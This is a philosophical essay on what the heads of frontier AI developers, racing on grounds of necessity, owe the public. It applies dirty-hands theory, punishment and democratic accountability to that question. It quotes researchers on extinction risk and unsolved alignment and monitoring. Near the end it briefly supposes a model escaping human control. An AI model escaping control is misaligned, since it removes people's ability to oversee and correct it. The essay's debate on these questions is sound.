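# What AI Leaders Who Race on Grounds of Necessity Owe the Public: Disclosure, Defence and Judgment

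## What does it mean to race on grounds of necessity?

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Some of their leaders believe both that the technology could do enormous harm and that they ought to build it quickly. They reason that somebody else will build it anyway, and would probably do it worse.

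The harm they have in mind is far greater than that of a faulty product. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). This is one man's estimate, and there are no past cases to check it against. Still, he works for a company building the technology, and nobody asked most of the people the danger would reach.

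Political philosophers since at least Machiavelli have written about leaders who do wrong because the alternative looks worse. Such leaders are now said to have dirty hands, meaning that they did what was best overall and still committed a real wrong by doing it. The theorist Michael Walzer held that such a leader should accept punishment, and Dennis Thompson held that the leader's acts should be defensible in public. Both were thinking mainly of politicians. Before asking whether their demands also apply to the heads of AI companies, it helps to set out the companies' argument step by step.

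### The race argument

Here "we" can be a company or a country.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. Others would build it less safely than we would, or use it worse.
3. Our taking part lowers the total danger.
4. So we must build it fast, even though this endangers people who never agreed to it.

Governments reason this way as well as companies. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as Axios reported. If China were to pull ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". The first remark is the premise that AI will arrive regardless, and the second is the premise about worse hands in nearly its strongest form. Bessent did not mention the people whom American racing endangers or say that American racing makes the world safer on balance. He came closer to saying so in November, when he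 called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A company's rival can also be in its own country. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in the same week of September that he was leaving Anthropic, described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, both American firms, and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

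Even if AI is coming and a particular developer is more careful than its rivals, it does not follow that its taking part lowers the total danger, because its entry may frighten the others into going faster. Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe if the developer stays out and *q* for the chance if it joins, including any effect it has on the others' pace. The race argument depends on *q* being smaller than *p*. To use invented figures, if *p* is 12% and *q* is 10%, joining lowers the danger, but everyone alive still faces a one-in-ten risk that the developer helped to create. If joining speeds the rivals up enough to make *q* 13%, the argument fails even if the developer is the most careful in the field.

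Even if taking part helps, a developer could take part slowly. The argument that it must build fast therefore needs another premise, usually that only developers at the front can influence how the technology turns out, or that a careful developer in second place protects nobody.

Some people deny that there is a race in the sense that matters. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that many groups are building AI very fast, but treats whether going fast serves even their own interests as a separate question. She compares them to cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing what is inside.

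### Dirty hands

Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The best-known example in *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) is a politician who wins office during a long colonial war after sincerely promising peace and decolonisation. He travels to the colonial capital to open negotiations with the rebels and finds the city in the grip of a terrorist campaign. His first decision is whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to go off within twenty-four hours. He orders the torture, even though he believes it is always wrong and said so angrily during his campaign.

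Walzer thinks that the politician should give the order, and that he commits a moral crime by giving it. It is not enough for him to feel terrible. Augustine's soldier, who kills in a just war, may feel terrible too, but Augustine thinks he has done nothing wrong. Walzer's politician is guilty, and his willingness to admit and bear that guilt is, for Walzer, the only evidence he can offer that he is both hard enough for politics and good enough for it.

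Many philosophers deny that the politician's order to torture could be both right and wrong. Kai Nielsen, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, holds that someone facing two evils should choose the lesser, and that feeling guilty afterwards is different from being guilty. Absolutists also reject the paradox, but on the grounds that torture is forbidden, so the politician should have refused and kept his hands clean. Walzer replies to people like Nielsen that a moral rule still applies when someone overrides it. A person who breaks a promise for an excellent reason usually still explains himself, and may try to make it up to the other party.

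The dispute matters for the race argument, which does not by itself settle whether the developer has done anything wrong. A developer who agrees with Nielsen will reason that if joining cuts the risk from 12% to 10%, then joining was simply correct, and the people exposed to the remaining 10% have no complaint against the developer in particular. On Walzer's view, they might well have one. Exposing people to a risk of death without their agreement ordinarily wrongs them, and having a good reason to do it does not mean they agreed.

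Scholars also disagree about whether a company executive can have dirty hands at all. Giovanni Giorgini (2023), in *Machiavellian Variations, or When Moral Convictions and Political Duties Collide*, treats the problem as one for politicians, because they are responsible for the ultimate decisions. Leo Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, treats it as a moral problem that is not unique to politics. Walzer allowed that people can get their hands dirty in private life too. One of his reasons for singling out politicians was that they take risks for the general good that endanger other people, and this description fits the head of a frontier developer rather closely.

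### Excuse and justification

People who plead necessity often mix two kinds of defence. An excuse typically admits a fault and explains why the person should not bear the full blame for it, while a justification denies any fault. Walzer, who borrows the distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin, finds both in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind." "I must be cruel" is the excuse, since Hamlet admits to cruelty and pleads that he has no choice. "Only to be kind" is the justification, since he expects a greater kindness to come of it, though he still calls the act cruel.

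"We can't pause" sounds like an excuse, because nobody blames a person for failing to do the impossible. But Bessent admitted no fault, and "can't" here cannot mean physically unable, as it does when someone says they can't lift a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a wartime parallel. The British leaders who called it necessary to bomb German cities could have refused to do it, and before the war they had declared that they would refuse. "Necessary" in such cases means that the alternative was unacceptable. That is a judgment about how bad the alternative would have been, which other people can examine and reject.

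When a developer's chief executive pleads that the company has no choice, a listener may fairly ask which of two defences this is. "We are exposing you to a danger you never agreed to, and we think the alternative was worse" is a dirty-hands defence, which admits a wrong and gives a reason for it. "We are making you safer" is only a justification, and a person who believes it has to answer only for whether the belief is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for the first defence, since a fully justified act would seem to need no excuse. Walzer's account leaves that tension in place, and some later writers resolve it by treating dirty hands only as an excuse.

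### When a plea of necessity holds

A necessity claim is the plea that a wrongful act was the only way to prevent something much worse. It usually requires that the danger be grave, that there be no less harmful way to avert it, and that the act have a real prospect of helping. The torture case is almost designed to meet these conditions, since bombs are about to kill people in their homes, there is no time for anything else, and the prisoner probably knows where the bombs are.

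Walzer's view of how grave the danger must be changed over time. In 1973 he was willing to count a corrupt bargain with a local party boss, made to win an important election, as a case of dirty hands. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces, he reserved the plea for threats to the survival of a whole community. Human extinction would meet even that standard, and so, on many views, would permanent domination by a hostile power. The danger must also persist. Walzer defended the bombing of German cities only for the early part of the Second World War, while a Nazi victory was a real possibility, and condemned the bombing that followed. By the same reasoning, a developer that claims it has to race would have to show this again whenever the position of its rivals changed. Bessent remarked in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own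 supply of AI chips, as AsiaOne reported. This does not refute his earlier remark, because chips are only one ingredient and a country can train strong models on chips it buys or rents, but developers should take it into account when judging whether they still have to race.

It is harder to establish that there is no less harmful way, because one has to know what would have happened if somebody had tried the alternatives. Walzer was scathing about terrorists who claimed to have no other option. He wrote that their "last resort" had only a "notional finality", because they called it last to excuse themselves without having actually worked through the alternatives. The obvious alternative to racing is an agreement to slow down, and "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction about what would happen if someone sought one. Some agreement is evidently possible. Washington and Beijing arranged a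 direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later in November, by Bessent's account, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. None of these measures is a pause, and Bessent insisted that the competition would continue. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that Chinese refusal was not the only obstacle.

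However great the danger, the plea of necessity fails if the act would not avert it. Walzer imagined Jewish militants attacking German civilians in the 1940s. He thought the attacks would have been excusable if they were likely to stop the mass murder of the Jews, but that they almost certainly would not have stopped it. A developer's plea likewise depends on whether being first would help. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful company that builds one first may be in much the same trouble as a careless one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, Axios reported.

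Unlike the politician in Walzer's torture case, who had opposed the war and planted no bombs, a frontier developer is one of the parties making the situation dangerous. Each company that races is part of the reason its rivals give for racing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who plead necessity should be working to change the circumstances that force the choice on them, and without such efforts the plea "should ring hollow". That demand seems right for cases like this, and a company could meet it, for instance, by pressing for rules that would bind itself along with everyone else.

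### Accountability, forum and publicity

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and attach consequences. Those others are called the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, a company's board or the public. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. A chief executive who publishes an essay on why the company must race has explained something, but readers cannot make the executive answer follow-up questions, and nothing need happen if they find the essay unconvincing. A board that can dismiss the executive is a forum in the full sense, provided it knows enough to question the executive's conduct.

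Publicity requires that decision-makers be able to state their reasons openly to the people affected or, in a stronger version, that they actually do so. A developer could meet the weaker version without saying anything, as long as its reasons would be defensible if people heard them. Publicity is also distinct from accountability. A parliamentary committee that questions an executive behind closed doors, with the power to act on what it hears, provides accountability with little publicity. The executive's essay makes the reasons public but does little to hold the executive accountable.

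Walzer's readers can judge his politician because Walzer tells them the facts: there are bombs, the prisoner probably knows where they are, and time is short. Nobody has given them comparable facts about a frontier developer. Much of the evidence on whether it is safer than its rivals, what its unreleased models can do and how its entry changed other companies' plans is held inside the companies by people with a large financial stake in the answer. If the race argument is sound, the people endangered by the race may still be owed something because they had no say in it. A separate question is what a leader who relies on the argument owes them while outsiders cannot tell whether it is sound.

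## Must a leader with dirty hands accept punishment?

Suppose the race argument is sound but the head of a frontier developer has still wronged the people who must live with the remaining risk. Walzer held that a leader in that position should face a penalty. He reached this view by comparing accounts by Niccolò Machiavelli, the sociologist Max Weber and the novelist and playwright Albert Camus of what becomes of a good person who does something terrible for good reasons. He thought each account was partly right.

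### Three accounts of the price

Machiavelli's founder of a republic has to do dreadful things. Romulus murders his brother, and Numa lies to the people. Machiavelli wrote that when "the act accuses, the result excuses". Walzer thinks the crimes are still wrong on this view, though readers often take the line to mean that success makes them right. If it did, nobody would need to learn how not to be good, which is what Machiavelli claims to teach. The murder remains a crime, and people either decide that the city was worth it or forget the murder when they praise the city. A prince who does bad things badly loses power and glory, but only because he failed. Machiavelli names no penalty for the wrong itself, and he gives no hint of what the prince should think of himself afterwards.

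Weber describes the inner life of such a leader. His politician wants both to do good in the world and to save his soul, finds that using violence rules out having both, and knowingly gives up his soul, suffering for it ever after. Walzer wants politicians to feel something like this, but objects that nobody else can check it, because the suffering leader "himself fixes the price he pays". Some such leaders are hypocrites, and some enjoy suffering. Even a sincere leader's choices are limited only by how much suffering he can bear, when they should be limited by how much the rest of us can bear. Walzer also thinks the suffering sometimes needs public expression, because this confirms that certain acts are wrong. And he thinks it needs an end, since nobody should want to be ruled by people who believe their souls are already lost.

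Edward Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, adds that the theory of dirty hands can flatter the people it describes by presenting them as martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else. Weber thought vanity the great enemy of good political conduct, and warned that it is intoxicating to feel one has a hand on the wheel of history. An executive who talks about the burden of building a technology that might kill everyone may be sincere and still find the burden attractive.

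In Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists in 1905 kill and are then willing to die. Their execution by the regime they are attacking completes what they set out to do, and they owe nothing more. Walzer finds Camus's politics extreme but thinks they exaggerate a sensible doctrine, in which a leader commits a definite crime and undergoes a definite penalty, after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. Walzer gives a much milder example in a footnote. Basil, a fourth-century bishop of Caesarea, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war might do well to abstain from communion for three years. Basil was thinking of impurity more than guilt, but his penance had a fixed length, and someone other than the soldier proposed it.

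Walzer prefers Camus's view mainly because it makes people imagine a penalty that fits the crime, and so examine the crime closely. He also sees a practical benefit in a penalty, which discourages leaders from breaking moral rules too quickly or too often when they can never be certain that doing so is the best way to get what they want.

### Civil disobedience without a judge

Walzer compares the leader who accepts punishment to someone who commits civil disobedience. Both break a rule because they believe they should, and both acknowledge it by accepting the consequences. But the state punishes people who break its laws for moral reasons, while "no one provides the punishment" for leaders who break moral rules for reasons of state. These leaders usually act in an official capacity, and Walzer can think of no authority, short of a priest in a confessional, that could punish them. If there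 were one, he says, dirty hands would be no problem, because we would honour the leader for the good and punish him for the bad. Without one, he can only hope that societies might deny power and glory to the greatest liars, though he concedes that a lucky few will achieve enough to make everyone forget their lies.

An executive's position differs from that of both a head of government and a civil disobedient. Ordinary courts can try an executive more easily than a head of government, because the executive holds no public office. But building powerful AI quickly is not generally a crime, so an executive who wanted to accept punishment as a civil disobedient does would usually have no charge to face.

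There may be more ways to punish a leader than Walzer thought. Zaibert defines punishment, roughly, as painful treatment that we inflict on someone in response to a wrong we believe they have done. On this definition, friends can punish as well as states. Zaibert gives the example of someone who discovers that a best friend has done something horrible, and wonders whether to punish her because she deserves it, to teach her something, or to make her think twice next time. Philosophers ask the same questions about prisons. Engineers who refuse to work for an executive, or a university that withdraws an honorary degree, are therefore punishing the executive, even if no court has the power to.

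Informal punishment, however, lacks the protections of a trial. If you learn what a friend did by reading her diary and punish her for it, Zaibert remarks, she cannot ask for a mistrial. People who shun someone also don't usually agree on how long to continue. This bothers Zaibert less than it would bother Walzer, because Zaibert suspects that the demand for a "determinate" penalty fits poorly with the complexity of moral life that Walzer otherwise insists on. For executives, though, the demand seems reasonable, because a rich and admired person can outlast a vague penalty.

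### The case against punishing someone who did right

The philosophers Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels accept that people can have dirty hands but deny that anyone should punish them for it. *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (de Wijze 2012) sets out their objections in order to answer them. Levy's central argument is that people deserve blame only if they had an option that would have avoided it. In a real case of dirty hands every option involves a serious wrong, so a leader who picks the least bad one is blameless, and it is unjust to punish the blameless. Meisels sees no paradox here and says that punishing someone who acted in good faith and with proper caution is "simply wrong".

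The standard purposes of punishment do little to justify punishing a leader with dirty hands, as de Wijze concedes. Deterrence makes little sense if we hope that the next leader in the same position will do the same thing. It is hard to say that a leader deserves punishment for a wrong act that was also the right one, done from the right motive. A punishment meant to send a message would have to express both condemnation and gratitude. Levy adds that anyone who defends the punishment purely by its good effects is reasoning in a way that implies the leader did nothing wrong.

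The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two more problems with punishment. If citizens wanted the deed done and benefited from it, they look like hypocrites when they single out one person for punishment. And if punishing a leader who acted rightly dirties the punishers' own hands, as Walzer admitted it would, then they too must be punished, and so must whoever punishes them, without end. The charge of hypocrisy has less force for AI companies, because no electorate chose their leaders or told them to race. It would still apply to the companies' investors if they acted as judges.

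de Wijze accepts that the usual purposes fail and offers three of his own.

- **Catharsis.** Punishment lets the leader atone and return to the community in good standing. If the leader acted in a public or professional role, de Wijze thinks that the punishment should be public too, and that the appropriate authorities should enforce it.
- **Recognition of evil suffered.** Accepting punishment acknowledges that the victims matter, and that the leader wronged them even if it was unavoidable. De Wijze thinks good people are especially prone to forget this, because necessity offers them such an easy way to stop feeling guilty.
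- **Causal responsibility.** People can owe something for what they brought about even if they could not have avoided it. Oedipus did not mean to kill his father or marry his mother, but he blinded himself and went into exile, and de Wijze does not think he was being irrational.

The argument from catharsis works best for leaders who already believe they did wrong. An executive who says "we are making you safer" sees nothing to atone for, so punishment is unlikely to bring them catharsis. The argument from causal responsibility proves less than de Wijze wants, since one can agree that Oedipus was right to feel polluted and still think it would have been monstrous for a court to blind him. The appeal to the victims seems the strongest of the three, because it does not depend on the leader's state of mind and concerns the people whom the race argument tends to treat as a number. But it shows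 most clearly that someone must acknowledge the wrong. De Wijze still has to explain why an apology and compensation, roughly what Levy proposes, would not be enough.

Levy's argument is weaker when applied to AI companies because it assumes that no blameless option existed. A head of government with bombs about to go off cannot resign from the situation, but an executive could have declined to found or join a frontier developer. Walzer thought that private people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, while politicians arguably give it up. If so, staying out was blameless and Levy's argument does not protect those who went in. Zaibert denies that this right exists. He thinks that a private person who refuses to get involved, when getting involved would prevent something worse, can be as open to criticism as a politician who refuses. An executive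 who agrees with Zaibert can coherently say that staying out would have been wrong too, but this position requires real confidence that joining lowered the danger.

The objection that it is unjust to punish the blameless applies to imposing a penalty, not to accepting one. Camus's assassins and people who commit civil disobedience offer themselves for punishment, and a penalty wrongs someone who willingly accepts it much less, if at all. This also makes the regress much less of a problem, since the punishers then have little to atone for. So a leader who says "I wronged you, and I had to" has poor grounds for refusing a reasonable penalty that others set. The leader could consistently refuse by denying any wrong, but would then give up the dirty-hands defence.

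### Penalties an executive could bear

Walzer's discussion yields three conditions for a penalty. It should be determinate, so that everyone knows what it is and when the leader has completed it. It should fit the wrong, and the leader should not set it alone.

Fit is the hardest to satisfy. With the invented figures used earlier, a developer that joins the race lowers everyone's chance of death from 12% to 10%. Among about eight billion people, that prevents 160 million expected deaths and leaves 800 million, for which the developer shares responsibility with its rivals. No penalty on one person could be proportionate to that many deaths, and de Wijze rightly rules out cruel or gratuitous penalties. But a penalty can still fit the kind of wrong done. The executive made a decision for other people without asking them and gained power, money and perhaps fame from it, so a fitting penalty would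 take some of those away.

| Penalty | Determinate? | Fits the wrong? | Who sets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | Yes | Poorly | A court |
| Civil liability | Yes, once there is harm to measure | Partly | A court, or the parties who settle |
| Loss of office | Yes, with a bar on returning | Well | A board, shareholders or a regulator |
| Forfeited gains | Yes, if a formula fixes the amount | Well | Whoever can enforce the agreement |
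| Formal censure | In its wording only | Partly | A parliament or professional body |
| Self-imposed penance | Rarely | Depends on the leader | The leader |

Criminal law is poorly suited to punishing leaders with dirty hands. As far as de Wijze knows, it does not recognise a wrong that is justified but still deserves punishment. A court acquits if it accepts necessity as a justification, and otherwise convicts the leader as an ordinary offender. Neither outcome is the mixture of honour and punishment that Walzer had in mind. Statutory fines exist for failing to publish safety plans or report incidents, but a developer that made these disclosures could race at full speed without incurring one.

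Civil liability avoids Levy's objection, because someone can owe compensation without being to blame. In *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, Christina Nick (2025) uses an example from the philosopher David Miller. A man walking carefully along the pavement stumbles and knocks someone over. He did nothing wrong, but he has a stronger duty to help than other passers-by, because he caused the fall and such falls are foreseeable. Nick argues that officials with dirty hands owe reparations on the same basis.

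Her main case also shows how compensation can fall short as a penalty. In July 1972 three car bombs killed nine people in Claudy, Northern Ireland. The police suspected a Catholic priest, James Chesney, but never questioned him. According to a 2010 Police Ombudsman's report, the Secretary of State, a cardinal and the chief constable conspired to cover up his suspected involvement, and he moved quietly across the border. Arresting a priest might well have made a very violent year worse, so the officials may have had a real conflict of duties. The government apologised in 2010. Nick reports that the survivors and bereaved families received compensation from the police and government only after a long legal battle, in a confidential settlement with no admission of liability. Such a settlement may be worth having, but it does little to confirm in public that the act was wrong. In a company, the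 firm or its insurer commonly pays, so compensation costs the executive little. That arrangement may still be fair, since Nick thinks there is a good case that those who benefit from a justified wrong should help compensate its victims.

Loss of office is closer to what Walzer wanted, because it takes away power. It needs a bar on returning, or the executive can start another company. But if the race argument is sound, removing the more careful leader in the middle of the race might put everyone back at 12%, so the executive can plead necessity again to escape the penalty. One solution would be for the executive to leave office when the danger has passed, much as Camus's assassins carry out the attack before they go to the scaffold. But whoever wins a race to build the most powerful technology in the world will be well placed to break a promise to step down.

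Forfeiting gains has fewer difficulties. An executive could make a legally enforceable commitment, in advance, that everything above an ordinary salary will go to a fund the executive does not control. This meets all three conditions fairly well. It also addresses the suspicion, which Walzer reports, that politicians act for themselves while claiming to act for us. Ordinary philanthropy does not achieve this, because a donor who chooses the amount, the cause and the timing decides his own penalty, like Weber's hero, and usually gains honour by it.

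Unlike the other options on the list, formal censure can praise and condemn at once. Nick mentions a passage in Walzer's later writing about the British bombing of German cities, where Walzer says Churchill should have praised the aircrews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done. A parliament could speak about a developer in the same way. But censure by itself is easy to issue, and inquiries have criticised leaders who pleaded necessity without anyone going on to punish them.

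Penance also has value. De Wijze counts resignation as a form of self-punishment that would sometimes be appropriate, and Basil's three-year penance would satisfy Walzer in form, since a bishop set its length. But penance fails when only the penitent can see it. An executive who mentions losing sleep over the risks has offered the public nothing it can verify or call complete.

### Risk, catastrophe and success

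Most discussions of dirty hands concern a victim whom someone has already tortured or killed. An executive who exposes people to a 10% risk will, nine times in ten, be able to point to a world that survived. Walzer considered a similar problem in a footnote on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who seemed to think that leaders may set aside their guilt once the good result arrives. Walzer disagreed. The victims might absolve the leader, he wrote, but "history has no powers of absolution", and actual outcomes have many causes, some accidental. Survival would not show that the developer had lowered the danger, since the world would most likely have survived if the risk had been 12%.

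Zaibert discusses Chaim Rumkowski, who headed the Jewish administration of the Lodz ghetto under the Nazis. Rumkowski deported people to places he had reason to think were even worse, believing that he was saving as many others as he could. Lodz was the last ghetto the Nazis liquidated, and if the war had ended a few months earlier, he might have been credited with saving thousands of lives. Zaibert declines to judge him. But it is hard to see how the date the war ended could determine whether he had acted wrongly.

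If outcomes do not determine whether a leader should be punished, the penalty has to be for imposing the risk. This weakens some of the arguments above, because Oedipus's father was dead and Miller's pedestrian was on the ground, whereas a risk that never comes about may leave nobody worse off. The complaint that the developer risked people's lives without asking them still holds, however things turn out. The law already punishes some people for imposing risks, such as dangerous drivers who get home safely. But courts can say what careful driving is, while there is no agreed standard for a careful race to superintelligence. Nor is there an agreed figure for the risk, so a penalty that tried to match its exact size would be arbitrary.

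When several developers race, each can say that if a catastrophe comes, another developer will probably have caused it. Walzer notes that officers sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. He says this may ease the soldiers' feelings but can hardly relieve them of whatever responsibility they incur by serving on the squad. A developer that joined the race likewise has to answer for joining, whichever company's model turns out to be the dangerous one.

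If the catastrophe does come, there may be no courts, boards or parliaments left to punish the executive, and no victims alive to receive damages. The threat of later punishment is then empty in the case that matters most. An executive who died along with everyone else would not thereby be punished for causing the catastrophe, and the others never chose the gamble. Walzer observed of the politician who puts himself in danger that "politics, after all, is his adventure. It is not always ours." Any penalty meant to influence how executives treat the risk of extinction must therefore take effect before anyone knows the outcome. Executives can, for example, give up shares or control in advance.

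Success creates the opposite problem. Walzer's fallback was to deny the leader power and glory, but a developer that built superintelligence safely would have a great deal of both. Its head would probably also be very rich, and would be a strong candidate to join the lucky few whose crimes everybody forgets. A society that waited until the end of the race to decide on a penalty would be asking grateful people to punish a benefactor who might by then be more powerful than they were.

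Forfeiture agreed in advance would at least keep an executive from getting rich by racing. It would also give the public some evidence of motive, since an executive who would quit on those terms has a reason for racing other than that the alternative is worse. The company could still pay its staff and investors, because the penalty would fall only on the executive.

It would be fairer to make forfeiture a condition of running any frontier developer. If only executives who admit to having dirty hands had to forfeit anything, rivals who insist that they are simply making the world safer would keep everything, and executives would soon learn not to admit anything. But a condition that applied to everyone would not single anyone out as having done wrong, so it would work more like a tax than a punishment. Walzer wanted the penalty to uphold the moral rule as well as impose a loss on the leader,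 so somebody would still have to say publicly what the wrong was.

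## Who is owed a public defence of racing?

Walzer asks what the rest of us should do about a leader with dirty hands, as if the leader and the public were separate parties. The political theorist Dennis Thompson thought this view suited princes better than elected officials. In *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), he complained that earlier writers had failed to appreciate the difference democracy makes. An elected official acts for the citizens, with at least their implied approval, so they cannot judge the official as though the deed had nothing to do with them.

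### Democratic dirty hands

Thompson's official faces a problem of consent as well as the choice between two evils. In a passage de Wijze quotes in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014), Thompson says officials who gain the citizens' consent do not bear the guilt for the deed alone. Officials who act without it commit a further wrong by bypassing the democratic process. They also make it harder to tell whether the deed was justified, because people in a democracy settle such questions through open argument.

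Nick (2019), in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies*, gives the example of John Major, the British prime minister. In 1993 a leak revealed that he had been in secret contact with the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group. A few weeks earlier he had told parliament that talking to them would turn his stomach. Major had a good reason to talk, since it might help end a long conflict, and a good reason to keep the talks secret, since publicity might have wrecked them. But until the leak, voters who admired him for refusing to negotiate were wrong about what he was doing. Thompson argues that citizens cannot really approve or disapprove of what officials have done if they cannot know about it.

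Thompson (2018), in *Political Ethics*, replaces Walzer's question about how to discipline the leader with two others. He asks how citizens can call leaders to account for decisions they legitimately made in secret, and what compensation the state and its citizens owe the victims. Concealment especially worries him because it prevents citizens from judging a government's other wrongs, including its violence.

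Thompson says we should treat a leader's decision as an abuse of power, not a moral dilemma, if it lacks democratic legitimacy. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, describes the people behind it, especially Oliver North, as highly motivated, self-righteous and far outside the limits of their jobs. North may have sincerely believed that the policy was necessary, but by Thompson's test he could not plead dirty hands, because he had no authority to make that decision for the country.

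Some theorists think democracy leaves no room for dirty hands. David Shugarman calls democratic dirty hands a contradiction in terms, like a free slave, because a politician who undermines the democratic process destroys the means of judging the act. S. L. Sutherland adds that leaders who decide alone and in a hurry often judge badly. De Wijze replies that emergencies leave no time for debate, and that democratic government "is not a suicide pact". He wants citizens to judge the leader afterwards, through a select committee, a criminal trial or an election. He also accepts that a leader may have to deny the deed at the time, which other writers call wearing "clean gloves" over dirty hands.

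This is convincing when a bomb is due to explode tonight, but it helps a frontier developer much less. De Wijze himself says leaders should consult people beforehand if they can, and the AI companies have been racing for years.

### How much of the blame citizens share

If officials do wrong in our name, we may be partly responsible. Archard (2013), in *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, examines how far a public that authorises its politicians also gets dirty hands. He thinks the politicians' hands are dirtier, since they choose the deed and are closer to it. But he also accuses the public of a kind of bad faith, because it knows its politicians are doing something bad and pretends not to. Steven Lukes, writing about torture, wondered whether in such cases "we democratically endorse being non-democratic".

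De Wijze broadly agrees with Archard. In later work, which Nick discusses, he held that this collective responsibility falls equally on all citizens, including those who voted against the politician. Nick finds this too crude and holds that a citizen's share depends on what they contributed, how freely they did so, and what they knew or could have known. She argues that ignorance is not always an excuse, because citizens who maintain a system that lets politicians act unseen have contrived their own ignorance.

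Dobel worries that talk of shared guilt lets a leader spread the blame for a dirty deed over the whole population. This troubles Dobel because Thompson insists elsewhere in his book that individuals must answer for what large organisations do. Much of the consent is also weaker than it looks. Some people consent only afterwards and would have refused if asked beforehand. Others agree because they trust the leader who has been pressing the case. Dobel mentions the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. A few officials created that policy and also shaped public opinion about it, and the country took more than forty years to put it right.

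Similarly, an executive who has spent years telling legislators and voters that a rival must not win cannot treat any later agreement from them as independent permission.

### Nobody elected the executives

The discussion so far has been about leaders whom citizens chose. The public did not choose the heads of frontier developers, and people can draw opposite conclusions from this.

On one view, executives owe the public only what any business owes it. They should obey the law, tell customers and investors the truth, keep their contracts and pay for the harm they cause. Walzer distinguishes politicians from "other entrepreneurs" partly because an entrepreneur merely caters to our interests, while a politician claims to act on our behalf. Thompson traces the special permissions of public office, such as keeping secrets or using force, to the people for whom officials act. An executive acts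 for the company and its shareholders. If the public thinks the business is too dangerous, its representatives can pass a law. It is even somewhat presumptuous for a company to offer to answer to humanity, which never appointed it.

This view takes away a developer's best excuse. A prime minister can say that the public gave her the job knowing she might have to do such things. Nobody gave AI executives the job of doing something terrible for the good of humanity. They cannot plead democratic dirty hands, because by Thompson's test their conduct is closer to an abuse of power than to a dilemma.

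Public office also comes with restrictions that business does not impose. Thompson (1991), in *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, recalls the confirmation hearings of Charles Wilson, a General Motors executive nominated as US Secretary of Defense. Wilson did not want to sell his shares in the company. He told the senators he had thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, "and vice versa", but they made him sell. The head of a frontier developer may be just as sure that the company's success is good for the world, but can keep their shares.

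Ordinary businesses also owe more than the phrase suggests. If the owner of a chemical plant admitted that the plant had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the town, but explained that a rival was about to build a worse one next door, the town would close the plant, or at least insist on deciding for itself whether the plant should run.

The opposite view is that executives owe the public more of an explanation than politicians do, because the public never authorised them. If you take your neighbour's boat without permission to rescue a swimmer, you owe him an explanation, however good the rescue was, but you wouldn't owe him one if he had told you to borrow it whenever you liked. Thompson's own reasoning supports this view. He thinks citizens share the guilt because they consented, so executives who act without that consent cannot pass any of their guilt to the public. They cannot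 easily pass it down to their engineers either. Thompson holds that people who run organisations can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. His example is a strong incentive to finish a job as fast as possible, which makes it more likely that safety will suffer.

Citizens also have less power over an executive than over a politician. They can vote out a politician who refuses to explain a decision, but they can't vote on who runs a company, and without an explanation they would struggle to know what law to ask for.

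Every motorist endangers strangers who never agreed to it, but motorists don't owe those strangers a public defence, because legislatures have decided how much risk motorists may impose and motorists answer to those rules. Where no legislature has decided how much risk of extinction a company may impose, the company is deciding it for everyone, and so owes everyone a defence.

Private organisations have faced terrible choices before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes aid agencies in refugee camps in the Congo, where armed factions exploited the agencies' food and medicine. The agencies could either leave and abandon people who were suffering, or stay and help to prolong the violence. Jennifer Rubenstein says that such agencies have "spattered" hands, because other people do the harm. A developer could also claim spattered hands if a customer misused its model, but not if the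 model escaped human control, because the developer would have built the dangerous thing itself.

The case for a stronger duty seems the better one, but explaining an action does not give someone the authority to do it. Someone who takes another person's boat every day ought to ask the owner's permission after the first time, even if he explains himself every evening.

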